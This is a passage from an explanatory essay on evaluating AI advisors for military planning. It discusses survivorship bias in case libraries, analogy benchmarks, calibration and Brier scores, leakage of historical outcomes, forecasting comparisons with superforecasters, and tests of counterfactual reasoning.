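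*STRATA* (2026) describes a more extreme failure in a simulated science laboratory. An agent retrieved a procedure for a task that looked similar but had the opposite goal, followed it exactly and received the lowest scores, −100 with one model and −80 with another. An agent without memory solved the task. Adding warning links for such opposites raised the average score across the laboratory's tasks from 78.7 to as much as 96.7. A military archive could likewise link each famous victory to a defeat that looked similar.

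### *Past Meets Present*

Most of these tests use invented stories and tasks, but *Past Meets Present* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) used real history. It gave a model the name and description of an event and asked for a similar one from the past. The test set contained 20 well-known analogies, such as COVID-19 and the influenza pandemic of 1918, and 160 events without an agreed match. The paper mainly tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B, so its scores are now out of date.

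The researchers tried choosing an event from a fixed collection, either by embedding alone or by letting the model pick from the ten closest matches. They also asked the model to name an event directly, or to propose ten, check that each had a Wikipedia article and then choose one. In another version, the model first summarised every event by topic, background, process and result.

The models sometimes invented events, and they often proposed events that involved the same country or people instead of the same underlying idea. The proposed remedy, self-reflection, has one instance of the model suggest five candidates and another accept one or send the list back with comments. It keeps the Wikipedia check to catch invented events.

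Self-reflection had the highest scores, and annotators from a history department also ranked it best. For events without an agreed match, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 3.69 out of a possible 7.7 with a direct request, 3.83 with summaries alone, and 3.93 with self-reflection. The second instance sent the list back in only about one case in ten, so reflection itself probably explains little of the gain over a direct request.

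The score measures how similar completed events are, and more than a third of it depends on how similar their results are. That makes sense for explaining the past, but an officer doesn't yet know how her battle will end. If she describes the result she wants, the method will rank battles that ended that way higher, much like the search for defeated blockades.

The wording of a request can also change which analogy a model chooses. When Li and colleagues described the crowd that stormed the US Capitol in January 2021 as defenders of democracy, the model chose the storming of the Bastille. It chose the Reichstag fire when they described the crowd as attackers of democracy. The effect is not universal, since the model chose the Pentagon Papers for two opposed descriptions of Edward Snowden's leaks. An officer could test for it by describing the enemy once as retreating and once as regrouping,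 and seeing whether the precedent changes.

### Good matching in a library of victories

Suppose an AI advisor estimates a plan's chance of success by finding the ten most similar past cases and calculating the share that succeeded. If its library contains only successes, the estimate will be 100 percent for every plan, however bad. If the library also contains failures, and four of the ten closest cases succeeded, the estimate will be 40 percent.

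The 40 percent figure can still be wrong for the officer who asked. Suppose she is outnumbered on open ground, none of her forces is faster than the enemy's, and commanders in her position win one time in ten. Her advisor can match her situation to past cases by troop numbers and terrain alone, or by speed as well.

| How the advisor picks ten cases | Only victories in the library | Defeats included |
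|---|---|---|
| By numbers and terrain | 10 wins (100%) | 4 wins (40%) |
| By numbers, terrain and speed | 10 wins (100%) | 1 win (10%) |

The AI advisor needs both a complete library of past battles and good matching to give the officer the right answer. Better matching still finds only victories if the library leaves out defeats. Adding the defeats isn't enough if the advisor still counts commanders whose faster forces won battles that the officer would probably lose.

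Adding a few defeats to the library removes only a little of the bias. Suppose 100 cases truly resemble the officer's plan, of which 40 are wins and 60 are defeats. If the library has all the wins but only a tenth of the defeats, it contains 40 wins and 6 defeats, and the advisor will estimate a success rate of 87 percent. Even with a complete library, ten cases are too few for a precise estimate, since four wins in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent.

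A language model doesn't have to count wins, and it can draw on general knowledge that the library lacks. The closest evidence on how it might respond to such a library comes from customer service. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had seven models decide refund, warranty and similar claims under written policies. Each claim was a close call, and the model saw it alongside three nearly identical claims with recorded decisions. Changing only the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's approval rate by 39 percentage points. The increase was 28 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 23 for GPT-6 Luna and 11 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The researchers detected no increase for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Warning DeepSeek that past records might be wrong reduced the effect to 22 points.

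A library of only victories is like a set of records all marked "approve", so it would probably make the more susceptible models too optimistic. The larger models were right to disregard the records in this test because the written policy decided each claim. In planning, however, past outcomes are the evidence, so a model that disregarded them would avoid being misled by a library of victories but would also learn nothing from one that included defeats.

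The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When Yao and colleagues removed the recorded decisions, all six Claude and GPT models approved fewer claims after seeing strong past claims than after seeing weak ones, by 13 to 41 points. DeepSeek showed the same tendency. A guest whose hot water ran out after ten minutes seemed to have a minor complaint compared with guests who had no water. A sound but ordinary plan might likewise look weak compared with Cannae. Famous victories could therefore make a model too hopeful about success in general and too critical of the plan it is judging. No published test shows which effect would be larger.

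Libraries of successes work in some settings. In *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents full records of successful runs at simulated household tasks. The records initially lowered gpt-5.4-mini's success rate from 78 to 60 percent. Using other models, the researchers traced the harm mainly to commands in the old records that no longer worked. For one small Qwen model, the original records lowered the success rate from 72 to 20 percent. Correcting 19 of the 877 lines they checked raised it to 82 percent, even though the library still contained only successes. Luck plays little part in such tasks, so copying successes is safer there than in war.

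Records of failure can add information about where a method stops working. In *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (2026), an agent with records of failures solved all three wave-simulation problems, but it solved only one when it had only records of successes. Three problems are too few to establish much, but the result fits the example of the officer, who most needs to know when envelopments fail.

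### Should people judge the analogies?

Puranam and colleagues propose that models generate many analogies and people decide which ones fit. The survey *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) reports that people tend to recall cases by surface similarity, even though they prefer deeper similarity when they judge an analogy. A model could therefore suggest useful precedents that an officer would not have remembered.

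No student judged GPT-4's suggestions, so the experiment did not test this arrangement. If the students had judged them as they judged the stories, they would have accepted about a third of the right analogies and 13 percent of the wrong ones. Since GPT-4 suggested nearly every analogy, right or wrong, the students would have done almost the same as they did without it. A model that generates analogies helps only if it supplies cases people don't already have, and these students already had both stories.

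The students were also beginners in strategy, and even with the hint they missed the right story two times out of three. Experienced officers may do better, but the experts in Green and Armstrong's test made worse predictions when they overruled their own analogies.

In some fields, the best models may already judge better than people. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) compared forecasts that models and people made about new business ventures before the results were known. The best model picked the more successful of two ventures about four times in five, and the best human about three times in five. Forecasting a venture's success differs from matching a precedent, but the result is a reason to test whether a human veto improves advice before relying on that veto.

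Human judgement also corrects poorly for defeats that are missing from the examples. Lifchits and colleagues found that people followed selected success stories even when they knew how the examples had been chosen. Even an officer who rejects every poor match can't learn how often the plan fails from the victories that remain.

Puranam and colleagues also suggest that people and models could search for analogies independently, and that their choices could then be compared. People would stay in practice, and could look more closely where the choices differed. How strictly to screen analogies also depends on whether missing a useful one or accepting a false one would do more harm. In a fast-moving crisis, missing a useful precedent may be worse than considering several bad ones, which favours a model that produces many candidates. Before an irreversible decision, accepting a false analogy may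 do more harm, which favours strict screening.

Dividing the task by who has the relevant information may work better. A model can search thousands of accounts and list defeats alongside victories, with the conditions each outcome seems to have depended on. The officer knows whether her force is faster than the enemy's, and she can check a single condition like that more reliably than she can judge a whole analogy. Researchers could test this by giving officers, models and mixed teams the same historical cases, with names and dates removed, and comparing their predictions with what happened.

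## Testing whether an advisor's probabilities can be trusted

As with the charge at Little Round Top, a single result cannot show whether an advisor estimated a plan's chances correctly. The officer needs a record of many estimates and their results, and she needs to know how the cases were chosen, because a biased selection can make a bad advisor look excellent.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

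An advisor is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies, so that about 70 percent of the plans it rates at 70 percent succeed. Discrimination is the extent to which plans with different ratings succeed at different rates. A useful advisor needs both. Commanders won 56 percent of the 1,000 invented battles, so an advisor that gave every plan 56 percent would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone choose between two plans.

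The Brier score, which dates from 1950, combines both qualities in one number. For each plan, the tester subtracts the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) from the stated probability and squares the difference. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. A forecaster who is always certain and right scores 0, one who is always certain and wrong scores 1, and one who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

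Exaggeration makes the expected score worse. If a plan has a 60 percent chance of success, rating it at 60 percent gives an expected score of 0.24, while rating it at 90 percent gives 0.33.

In 1973 Allan Murphy showed how to split the score into parts, a method that *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies to groups of language models:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

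Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the success rate of the plans that received it. Discrimination is the average squared gap between those success rates and the base rate. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, and for the 1,000 battles it is 0.56 × 0.44, or 0.246.

| Advisor's ratings | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
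| 60% for cautious plans, 40% for bold | 0 | 0.006 | 0.240 |
| 56% for every plan | 0 | 0 | 0.246 |
| 40% for cautious plans, 60% for bold | 0.040 | 0.006 | 0.280 |
| 90% for every plan | 0.116 | 0 | 0.362 |

The advisor that prefers bold plans rates them as more likely to succeed when they are less likely to, yet it gets the same discrimination score as the advisor that has the odds right. Discrimination measures only whether the two groups of plans succeed at different rates. The mistake about which group does better counts as miscalibration.

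Anyone who knows only the base rate can score 0.246, so an advisor has to beat that score to be worth consulting. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which tests models on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, includes a base-rate comparison for this reason. A low score is easy to get when the outcome is rare. If 5 percent of border disputes lead to war, a forecaster who always says 5 percent will score 0.048. Scores from different sets of questions are therefore comparable only if the sets are equally hard.

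### How a test made of victories hides the error

Suppose a developer uses only the 560 victories to test the advisor that always says 90 percent. Every rating misses by 0.1, so the advisor scores 0.01, which is nearly perfect. An advisor that always gives the true base rate scores 0.194 on the same victories. On all 1,000 battles, the first advisor scores 0.362 and the second 0.246, so the test on victories ranks the two in the wrong order.

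Adding a few defeats to the test set does not help much. If the set has all the victories and a random tenth of the defeats, the advisor that always gives 90 percent scores 0.068 and the one that gives the true base rate scores 0.202. The overconfident advisor even looks well calibrated, because 93 percent of the plans in this set succeeded. Testers can correct the scores by reweighting if they know that most of the defeats are missing, but they cannot detect this from the scores alone.

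An advisor trained on victories might well give ratings that are too high, but other causes could produce the same error. Kong and colleagues cite research suggesting that the usual methods of training models on human preferences encourage overconfidence, because they reward confident, specific answers more than admissions of ignorance. A complete test set would show whether an advisor is overconfident, but not why.

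The test set also has to be large. Suppose an advisor gives a group of plans a 70 percent chance of success, but such plans succeed only 60 percent of the time. A tester would need about 170 of those plans to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the error, and about as many more for each additional rating she wanted to check.

### Why past cases make poor tests

Past battles are convenient test cases because historians know how they ended, but the model's training data may include those outcomes. An advisor that gives Hannibal's plan at Cannae a 95 percent chance of success may be recalling the result. Its score would then be excellent but wouldn't show how accurately it would rate a new plan.

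An advisor with web search can also look up the result. Developers can limit the search to pages published before the event, but Kong and colleagues describe how later information still gets through. Editors update pages without changing the original date, and search engines rank old pages partly by clicks and links that came afterwards. In one study they cite, searches limited to documents from before 2020 still returned material shaped by the storming of the US Capitol in 2021. Kong and colleagues recommend searching archived copies of pages saved before the event.

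Such leaks have made some forecasters sceptical of impressive results on old questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that several papers claim language models have beaten superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. These papers rely on questions whose answers were already known, and many report problems with leaked information.

Even if the model has no memory of a battle and no access to the web, the person who writes the test knows the result. She may choose battles with striking outcomes, which brings survivorship bias into the test, and she may describe them with hindsight. For example, she might mention how tightly the Roman infantry was packed at Cannae, a detail that matters mainly because of what happened next. Choosing battles from a list compiled without regard to outcome, and having writers who don't know the results describe them, would avoid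 both problems.

### Ten battles with the names removed

De-identified cases are meant to stop a model from answering from memory. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making*, Doumanas, Soularidis and Kotis (2026) used ten such cases to compare three language models with six military officers. The researchers removed names, dates and places, and replaced equipment names with general categories, so that a Sherman became a "Medium Tank". They kept the terrain, the balance of forces and each side's objectives. The officers were two new second lieutenants, two captains with about 15 years of service and two colonels with more than 32.

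All participants answered the same series of questions about the two sides' strengths, opening moves, likely reactions and reasons for the outcome. Annotators compared each answer with a list of about 30 facts for that scenario, without knowing whether the answer came from a person or a model. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines the precision of a participant's claims with their recall of the listed facts.

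| Participant | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Best officer (a captain) | 0.893 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.874 |
| GPT-o3 | 0.865 |
| Lowest-scoring officer (a second lieutenant) | 0.847 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.806 |

The models were therefore close to the officers, and much faster. But none of the questions required a probability, so the results don't measure calibration. All nine participants also identified the winner of all ten scenarios, which would be surprising if the battles had been hard to predict. Even a forecaster with an 80 percent chance of being right about each battle would get all ten right only 11 percent of the time. Either the scenarios were lopsided or their descriptions revealed the winner.

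The high F1 scores may also partly reflect reading comprehension. Participants stated 75 to 87 percent of the listed facts. Some of these facts concerned terrain, weather and supplies, and participants could probably have taken many of them directly from the description.

#### Battles that never took place

Doumanas and colleagues describe the scenarios as historical battles and compare the answers with "actual historical results". They took the scenarios from the website of GHQ Models, a company that sells miniature tanks and ships for hobby wargames. Its *Scenarios* page lists real and imaginary battles without marking which are which.

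At least two of the ten scenarios never happened. NATO and the Warsaw Pact did not fight on the North German Plain in 1977, and Soviet forces did not invade Yugoslavia in 1969. A battle set in Western Sahara in 1996 is probably invented too, because a ceasefire had been in force there since 1991. For these scenarios, the "correct" winner can only be the one a game designer or the researchers had in mind. A model that picks the same winner may share their assumptions about war, so its agreement doesn't show that it can predict the outcome of a real one.

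The paper and the company's list also differ in smaller ways. The paper sets the scenario "Black, White and Red" in the Balkans, while the list sets it in Namibia. Two other scenarios do not appear on the list under the names the paper gives.

#### One run out of five

The researchers ran each model five times on every scenario but scored only the fifth run, and they give conflicting reasons. In one passage, they write that they selected the fifth run because it consistently had the most complete and coherent reasoning. In another, they write that they chose it before the experiments began, because earlier trials suggested that reasoning became more stable in later runs.

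If the researchers had chosen the fifth run in advance, the choice would have done no harm. It would still be puzzling, because each run began in a fresh session with no memory of the others, so there was no reason to expect the fifth to be better than the first. If they chose it after reading the answers, the comparison favours the models, because each officer answered only once. If a model's F1 score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best of five runs would score about 0.035 above the model's average, which is more than Claude's lead over the lowest-scoring officer. The other four runs are in a public repository, so anyone could settle the question by scoring them.

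#### What a failure to name the battle proves

To check that the models were not answering from memory, Doumanas and colleagues asked them whether each scenario resembled a known battle. No model named the correct battle. The imaginary battles passed this check automatically because there was no correct answer to give.

The researchers had also given the scenarios misleading titles to provoke false matches, so a wrong answer might reflect the title even if the description was familiar. One scenario was based on Salerno, where German forces counterattacked an Allied landing in Italy in 1943. The model whose answer the paper reproduces compared it with several river crossings of the Second World War. Although the model didn't identify the battle, it placed the scenario in the right war, and a model that connects a scenario with the Allied campaigns of 1943 has a strong clue about who won.

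A model can use what it has read about a battle without being able to name it, much as a person can remember how a film ends but not its title. A stricter check would ask the model which of four battles each scenario was based on. With ten real battles, a model that recognised none of them would get six or more right by guessing only about 2 percent of the time. Testers could also compare famous battles with obscure ones of similar difficulty. If a model predicts the famous ones much better, memory is a likely explanation. Testers should run the same checks on the officers, since military academies teach some of these battles.

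### WARBENCH and its memory checks

In a larger test, *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945, using databases of wars and legal cases. They removed the names of countries, places and people, then discarded any scenarios that failed a check for signs of memorisation.

In the first check, the researchers gave a model the beginning of a scenario and looked at whether its continuation closely matched the historical record. The second check used the probabilities that a model assigns to each word of a text. If the text was in the model's training data, fewer words tend to have very low probabilities. Developers of commercial models don't usually release these probabilities in enough detail, so the researchers could run the second check only on models with public parameters. They ran only the first check on the three commercial models, GPT-5.4 Pro,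 Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Both checks are stronger than asking a model to name the battle, but they are designed to detect memory of particular wording. A model trained on fifty accounts of a siege might be unable to continue any one of them, and so pass both checks, even though it has learned that the siege failed.

This matters less for WARBENCH than for a forecasting test, because WARBENCH scores plans out of ten for choice of targets, allocation of forces, timing and protection of friendly troops, and does not compare them with what happened. That avoids outcome bias, since a sound plan can earn full marks even if the real commander lost with a similar one. But the scores measure agreement with a checklist, so a plan that scores well can still fail in the field.

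The three language models that did the scoring were also among those being tested. In a comparison across 27 scenarios, they agreed with human experts 85 to 93 percent of the time when they followed the experts' checklists. The comparison covered violations of the laws of war but not tactical quality, where a model's preference for its own style of plan would be hardest to notice.

The study still bears on calibration, because Li and colleagues observed that models short of information often fell back on whatever was left, such as a simple comparison of troop numbers, instead of becoming more cautious. The researchers deleted sentences from the scenarios to imitate missing intelligence. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.84 with the full text, 0.74 with 40 percent of the sentences missing and 0.52 with 60 percent missing. Replacing 40 percent of the information with contradictory reports lowered its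 score further, to 0.48.

A worse plan is understandable when much of the intelligence is missing. An officer can allow for it if the advisor's confidence also falls, but WARBENCH did not collect probabilities, so it could not measure whether confidence fell. A tester could easily ask the advisor for them. With most of the relevant information removed, a calibrated advisor's probabilities should move towards the base rate.

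### Models trained only on older text

Another way to prevent a model from recalling a result is to train it only on text from before the event. A model trained on nothing written after August 1939 could rate plans from the Second World War without information about who won. It would also suit a test for survivorship bias, because it would have to base its ratings on the older victories and defeats that writers had recorded.

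The cut-off has to be genuine, and Kong and colleagues warn that a developer's stated date is not enough to establish this. Some models have given specific details of events after their official cut-off, and developers of commercial models disclose little about later updates. Kong and colleagues recommend repeating tests on open models. A tester can also ask a model about major events after the cut-off, though correct answers are more informative than wrong ones, because a model that fails to name an event, such as a battle, may still have learned about it.

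A more basic difficulty is that the test would use a different model from the one an officer has. There is far less text from before 1939 than from before 2026, so a model trained only on the earlier text would probably be weaker, and it would know nothing about drones or satellites. Even if that model were overconfident, a modern advisor might be well calibrated. The comparison would be more useful for finding out how a particular selection of history affects a model's ratings than for deciding whether to trust the officer's advisor.

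A cheaper option is to disconnect a current model from the web and ask it about the months since its training ended. This tests a system much closer to the one in use. But those months provide few military cases, and the test depends just as heavily on the cut-off date being accurate.

### Forecasts of events still to come

ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute and described by Epoch AI, asks about events that have not happened yet, so models cannot answer from memory. It collects new questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases, including one that records political violence. Models and people state their probabilities, and the organisers score them once the answers are known. Nobody can select questions by outcome, so failures are recorded as readily as successes.

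AI systems have improved quickly on such tests. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* put the best model's Brier score at 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. By July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several AI systems was no longer distinguishable from that of the superforecasters.

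The most recent results come from Metaculus, a forecasting platform that compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
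| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the difference in the latest season was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). That figure implies a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so either team could be slightly better. In the individual rankings, the professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten the season before.

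de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, describes changing his mind on the subject. He had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, and in August 2026 he judged them close. Bots then held first, fourth and fifth place in another Metaculus competition. He works with a company that builds AI forecasters, but the competition's results are public.

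The other side has a commercial interest too. Good Judgment, a company built around superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that ForecastBench compares the latest AI systems with human forecasts collected in 2024. The statistical adjustment that connects the two becomes less reliable over time. The criticism is fair, and the Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The criticism does not apply to the Metaculus results, where people and bots competed in the same season.

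Forecasters see the current market price when they answer the questions that ForecastBench takes from prediction markets. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that by 11 August, 442 of the 527 forecasters had done worse on these questions than the price they were given, and none, including the superforecasters, had clearly beaten it. A model could therefore score well by copying the market. There is no market price for an officer's new plan, so the questions generated from databases are a better guide to what she can expect from an advisor.

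### From forecasting questions to military plans

These results are good evidence that language models can give sensible probabilities, but they do not show that an officer's own advisor does. The Metaculus team was made up of the ten best bots, and a team of all 274 scored −12.1, so the choice of system matters a great deal. Many bots also search for news and combine several estimates, which an ordinary chat assistant may not do when somebody asks about an envelopment.

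The questions also differ. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that only a fraction of ForecastBench's questions have been resolved, and that most of those looked only a short time ahead. A model can often answer such questions by assuming that little will change. An attack plan is meant to change the situation, and its result may take months to become clear. Good forecasts of next week's exchange rate or next month's riot count are weak evidence that a model can rate such a plan.

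Armed forces could collect better evidence from their own exercises. Before each exercise, staff would write down what counts as success, and the advisor would rate the plan. Umpires who had not seen the rating would then record the result. A large training centre might accumulate the necessary 170 cases with similar ratings in a few years, although an update to the model could make the early ones obsolete. An advisor that proved overconfident in exercises would deserve suspicion in war. One that did well could still fail in war, because exercises leave out much of what decides real battles, including fear.

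Advice compares plans, but an advisor's record can cover only the plans that were carried out, because nobody sees how the others would have turned out. Suppose an advisor gives every bold plan a 30 percent chance of success when the true chance is 50 percent, and commanders carry out only plans rated above 50 percent. They will never try the bold plans, so the advisor's record could be perfectly calibrated despite this error.

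## Testing counterfactual reasoning

All advice depends on counterfactuals, which are claims about how rejected plans would have turned out. Saying that a bold attack won a battle implies that the alternative would have done worse. If a cautious plan would also have won, the victory is no reason for the next commander to be bold.

People often make counterfactual claims without noticing. In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock, a psychologist who studies political forecasting, recalls how Americans explained the fall of the Soviet Union. Conservatives said President Reagan had won the Cold War, and liberals said the Soviet economy was collapsing anyway. Both explanations depend on what would have happened if Reagan had lost the 1980 election, even though they sound like statements of fact.

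Organisations draw lessons in the same way. A review of an intelligence failure may conclude that the analysts would have avoided it by checking their assumptions, and checking assumptions then becomes standard practice. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, a programme description from the research agency of the US intelligence community, states that there is little evidence that such lessons are usually the right ones. An advisor that searches a military archive of lessons learned will find many such conclusions.

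### Pearl's three steps

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a standard method for working out a counterfactual. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, describe its three steps:

1. Infer the background conditions from what happened.
2. Change the decision, but leave those conditions as they were.
3. Recompute the result.

Suppose a commander thinks the enemy is equally likely to be exhausted or rested. Her chances of winning depend on the enemy's condition and on her plan.

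| Enemy's condition | Bold plan | Cautious plan |
|---|---|---|
| Exhausted | 90% | 95% |
| Rested | 30% | 55% |
| Average before the battle | 60% | 75% |

She chooses the bold plan and wins. The victory is a clue to the enemy's condition, because bold plans win three times as often against exhausted enemies as against rested ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the enemy was exhausted rises from 50 to 75 percent. Switching to the cautious plan and keeping the 75 percent figure gives

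0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 55% = 85%

The cautious plan would therefore probably have won too. If all other luck was independent between the two plans, there is only a 15 percent chance that boldness made the difference. Caution remains the better choice against the next enemy, even though boldness has just succeeded.

Survivorship bias and false analogy can both distort this calculation. An advisor that has read mostly about victories will overestimate the success rates in the table, and the error may be larger for bold plans. An advisor that relies on a false analogy may assume the wrong background conditions, such as that this enemy is as tired as the one in a famous battle.

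Miller and colleagues tested whether small networks of the type that underlies language models can learn the three steps. Each problem contained pairs of numbers produced by a hidden rule plus a random disturbance. If the rule is to double the first number and the pair is 3 and 9, the disturbance must be 3, so starting from 1 would have given 5. After training on many such problems, the best network's errors were close to the minimum possible. Such networks can therefore learn the method, but the disturbance in these problems can be calculated exactly from the rule and the pair, whereas much less can be inferred about the background conditions of a battle.

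### Tetlock and Belkin's criteria

Historians rarely have a table of success rates, so they have to judge a counterfactual by the quality of the argument for it. Tetlock and Belkin, in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, propose six criteria. Suppose a historian claims that the 20th Maine would have lost Little Round Top if it had held its line instead of charging. The criteria apply as follows:

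1. **Clarity.** The historian has to state which decision changes and what would have followed. Here the regiment stays in its line and loses the hill before dark.
2. **Compatible assumptions.** The reasons for expecting the outcome must fit the changed decision. If the colonel would have stayed only because fresh ammunition was coming, the historian can't also assume that the regiment would have run out.
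3. **Minimal rewriting of history.** The claim should alter as few established facts as possible. Changing one order is acceptable, but giving the regiment machine guns is not.
4. **Agreement with theory.** The reasoning should fit what scholars already know in general, for example about how soldiers without ammunition withstand repeated attacks.
5. **Agreement with statistics.** It should also fit known frequencies, such as how often regiments in this position held.
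6. **Testable implications.** The same reasoning should predict something that the historian can check elsewhere. If a lack of ammunition dooms a defence, other regiments that ran out should usually have lost their positions.

Nobody can check the counterfactual itself, so two historians could meet all six criteria and still disagree about whether the line would have held. The statistical criterion also needs a base rate, which is hard to find when the record leaves out failures.

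The sixth criterion partly answers the objection, because it tests the general reasoning on cases that did happen. If most regiments without ammunition kept their positions, the claim about Little Round Top would look weak, though that hill on that day could still have been an exception. Tetlock makes a modest case for historical counterfactuals. He thinks people become less overconfident when they see how debatable their assumptions are.

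Analysts who publish projections for several scenarios face a similar difficulty, because at most one scenario happens. *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds* (Howerton, 2025) compares three ways of estimating how wrong the other projections would have been. It does this in a simulation, where the right answers are known.

### WhatIfBench

A language model can easily write a fluent alternative history. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) measures how coherent such answers are. Its test, WhatIfBench, has 220 questions with no single correct answer: 113 on science and technology, 79 on history and society, and 28 that combine the two. The researchers selected them from 611 candidates found on websites such as Quora and an alternative history forum, partly by requiring a clear premise and consequences that unfold over several steps.

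The language model GPT-5.4 scores each answer. It first divides the answer into short claims and marks how they are connected. It then checks whether the answer explicitly supports each connection marked as causal. The share of these connections that are supported is the causal-validity score. GPT-5.4 also grades the answer from 1 to 10 on each item of a checklist written for the question, which includes keeping to the premise, explaining mechanisms and admitting uncertainty. The final score is the average of the two parts.

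| Model | Causal validity, science | Causal validity, history and society | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 72.8% | 57.4% | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.1% | 57.7% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.4% | 52.3% | 56.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.4% | 49.5% | 55.1% |
| Qwen3-Max | 64.9% | 49.4% | 52.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 57.7% | 49.6% | 52.0% |

A causal link counts as valid here if the answer's own text supports it, whether or not it is true. GPT-5.4 has instructions to reject a link that only historical knowledge supports. An answer could therefore earn credit for explaining clearly that Hannibal's elephants broke the Roman line at Cannae, although he had no elephants there, and lose credit for a correct link that it left implicit. An answer that ignores historical constraints can lose credit on the checklist, but that also depends on GPT-5.4's judgement.

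The scores are fairly reliable for what they cover. They correlated at 0.83 with human scores, while human scorers' results correlated at 0.94 with one another. The six models ranked in the same order when Claude Sonnet 5 replaced GPT-5.4 as judge. But human auditors found that about a tenth of the links GPT-5.4 had extracted were wrong, so some of the apparent faults may be scoring errors.

All six models scored 8 to 16 points lower on causal validity for history and society than for science. This gap matters to an officer who wants advice from past battles, but it depends heavily on the prompt. The researchers gave GPT-5.5 two other prompts designed for counterfactual questions. It scored 64 percent on science and 68 percent on history and society with one, and between 69 and 70 percent on both with the other. The original gap may therefore reflect how the model writes about history when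 the prompt doesn't ask for explicit causes.

Some of the errors, such as straying from the premise, would matter in military advice. This happened in 15 percent of GPT-5.5's weaker answers and in 30 to 39 percent of the other models' weaker answers. An advisor that made this error might start by assuming that Hannibal had no cavalry and then describe a battle that only his cavalry could have won.

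Easier tests can hide such problems. The same six models scored 90 to 93 percent on IfQA, which asks for short answers under a counterfactual premise. Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026) survey this research in *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* and conclude that counterfactual tests are scarce and mostly simple. They warn that high scores on one popular test do not show that a model can handle long cases with several interacting causes.

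### Worlds that researchers can rerun

Researchers can test counterfactuals in a computer game, which they can't do with history. They save the game, change one decision, play on from the same point and see what happens.

IARPA's FOCUS programme used this idea to study human judgement. Hundreds of people predicted outcomes in complex simulations, including the strategy game Civilization V. Tetlock, who took part, says the game resembles the real world because it is complex and partly random, and earlier events affect later ones. IARPA says FOCUS helped analysts answer counterfactual questions correctly, but its summary gives no accuracy figures.

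*A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021) reports some results from an IARPA-funded competition. Teams of three spent 12 hours over six days analysing one of five simulations and answered 18 questions about how it would have gone under different conditions. The researchers compared ways of combining the three members' forecasts, and the best one included each member's earlier forecasts as well as their final one.

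Giving more weight to people who had been accurate about the factual outcome made the combined forecast slightly worse than weighting everyone equally. The difference was 0.0019, and the poster doesn't report the overall error, so this is weak evidence. It is still a reason not to assume that an advisor with a good forecasting record will also be good at counterfactuals.

Researchers have also used simulations to test social science methods. *What can simulation test beds teach us about social science* (Naugle, Krofcheck and colleagues, 2023) describes a programme in which research teams studied simulated societies. The organisers knew the causal rules of these societies, so they could check what the teams inferred, predicted and recommended.

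*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) applied the approach to language models. The models read a report on the first 60 turns of a game of Freeciv, which resembles Civilization, and gave probabilities for later events. The researchers then copied the saved game and either switched a civilisation's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury. Each model forecast the altered game twice, once without knowing about the change and once after reading about it.

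Information about the change improved the average Brier score of each of the nine models, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and by 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. For comparison, their scores on ordinary questions about the game ranged from 0.220 to 0.313. The models evidently used the information, though for the gold this may have required little more than addition. Predicting the effects of a new government is closer to what an officer needs.

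Lee and colleagues also checked whether the word "if" was enough to change a forecast. When the prompt contained an empty condition, Claude Opus 4.5's score hardly moved, from 0.169 to 0.165. When the condition was the switch to a republic, the score rose to 0.360, which is much worse. So the model responded to the content of the condition, but a worse score doesn't show that it responded correctly. The result is also hard to reconcile with the improvements in the main test, unless the researchers scored these forecasts against the unaltered game.

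The models in this test did not see how the original game ended, so they could skip the first of Pearl's steps. A full counterfactual test would show them the original ending and then ask how the game would have gone under a republic. The teams in Widmer and colleagues' study did have information about what had actually happened.

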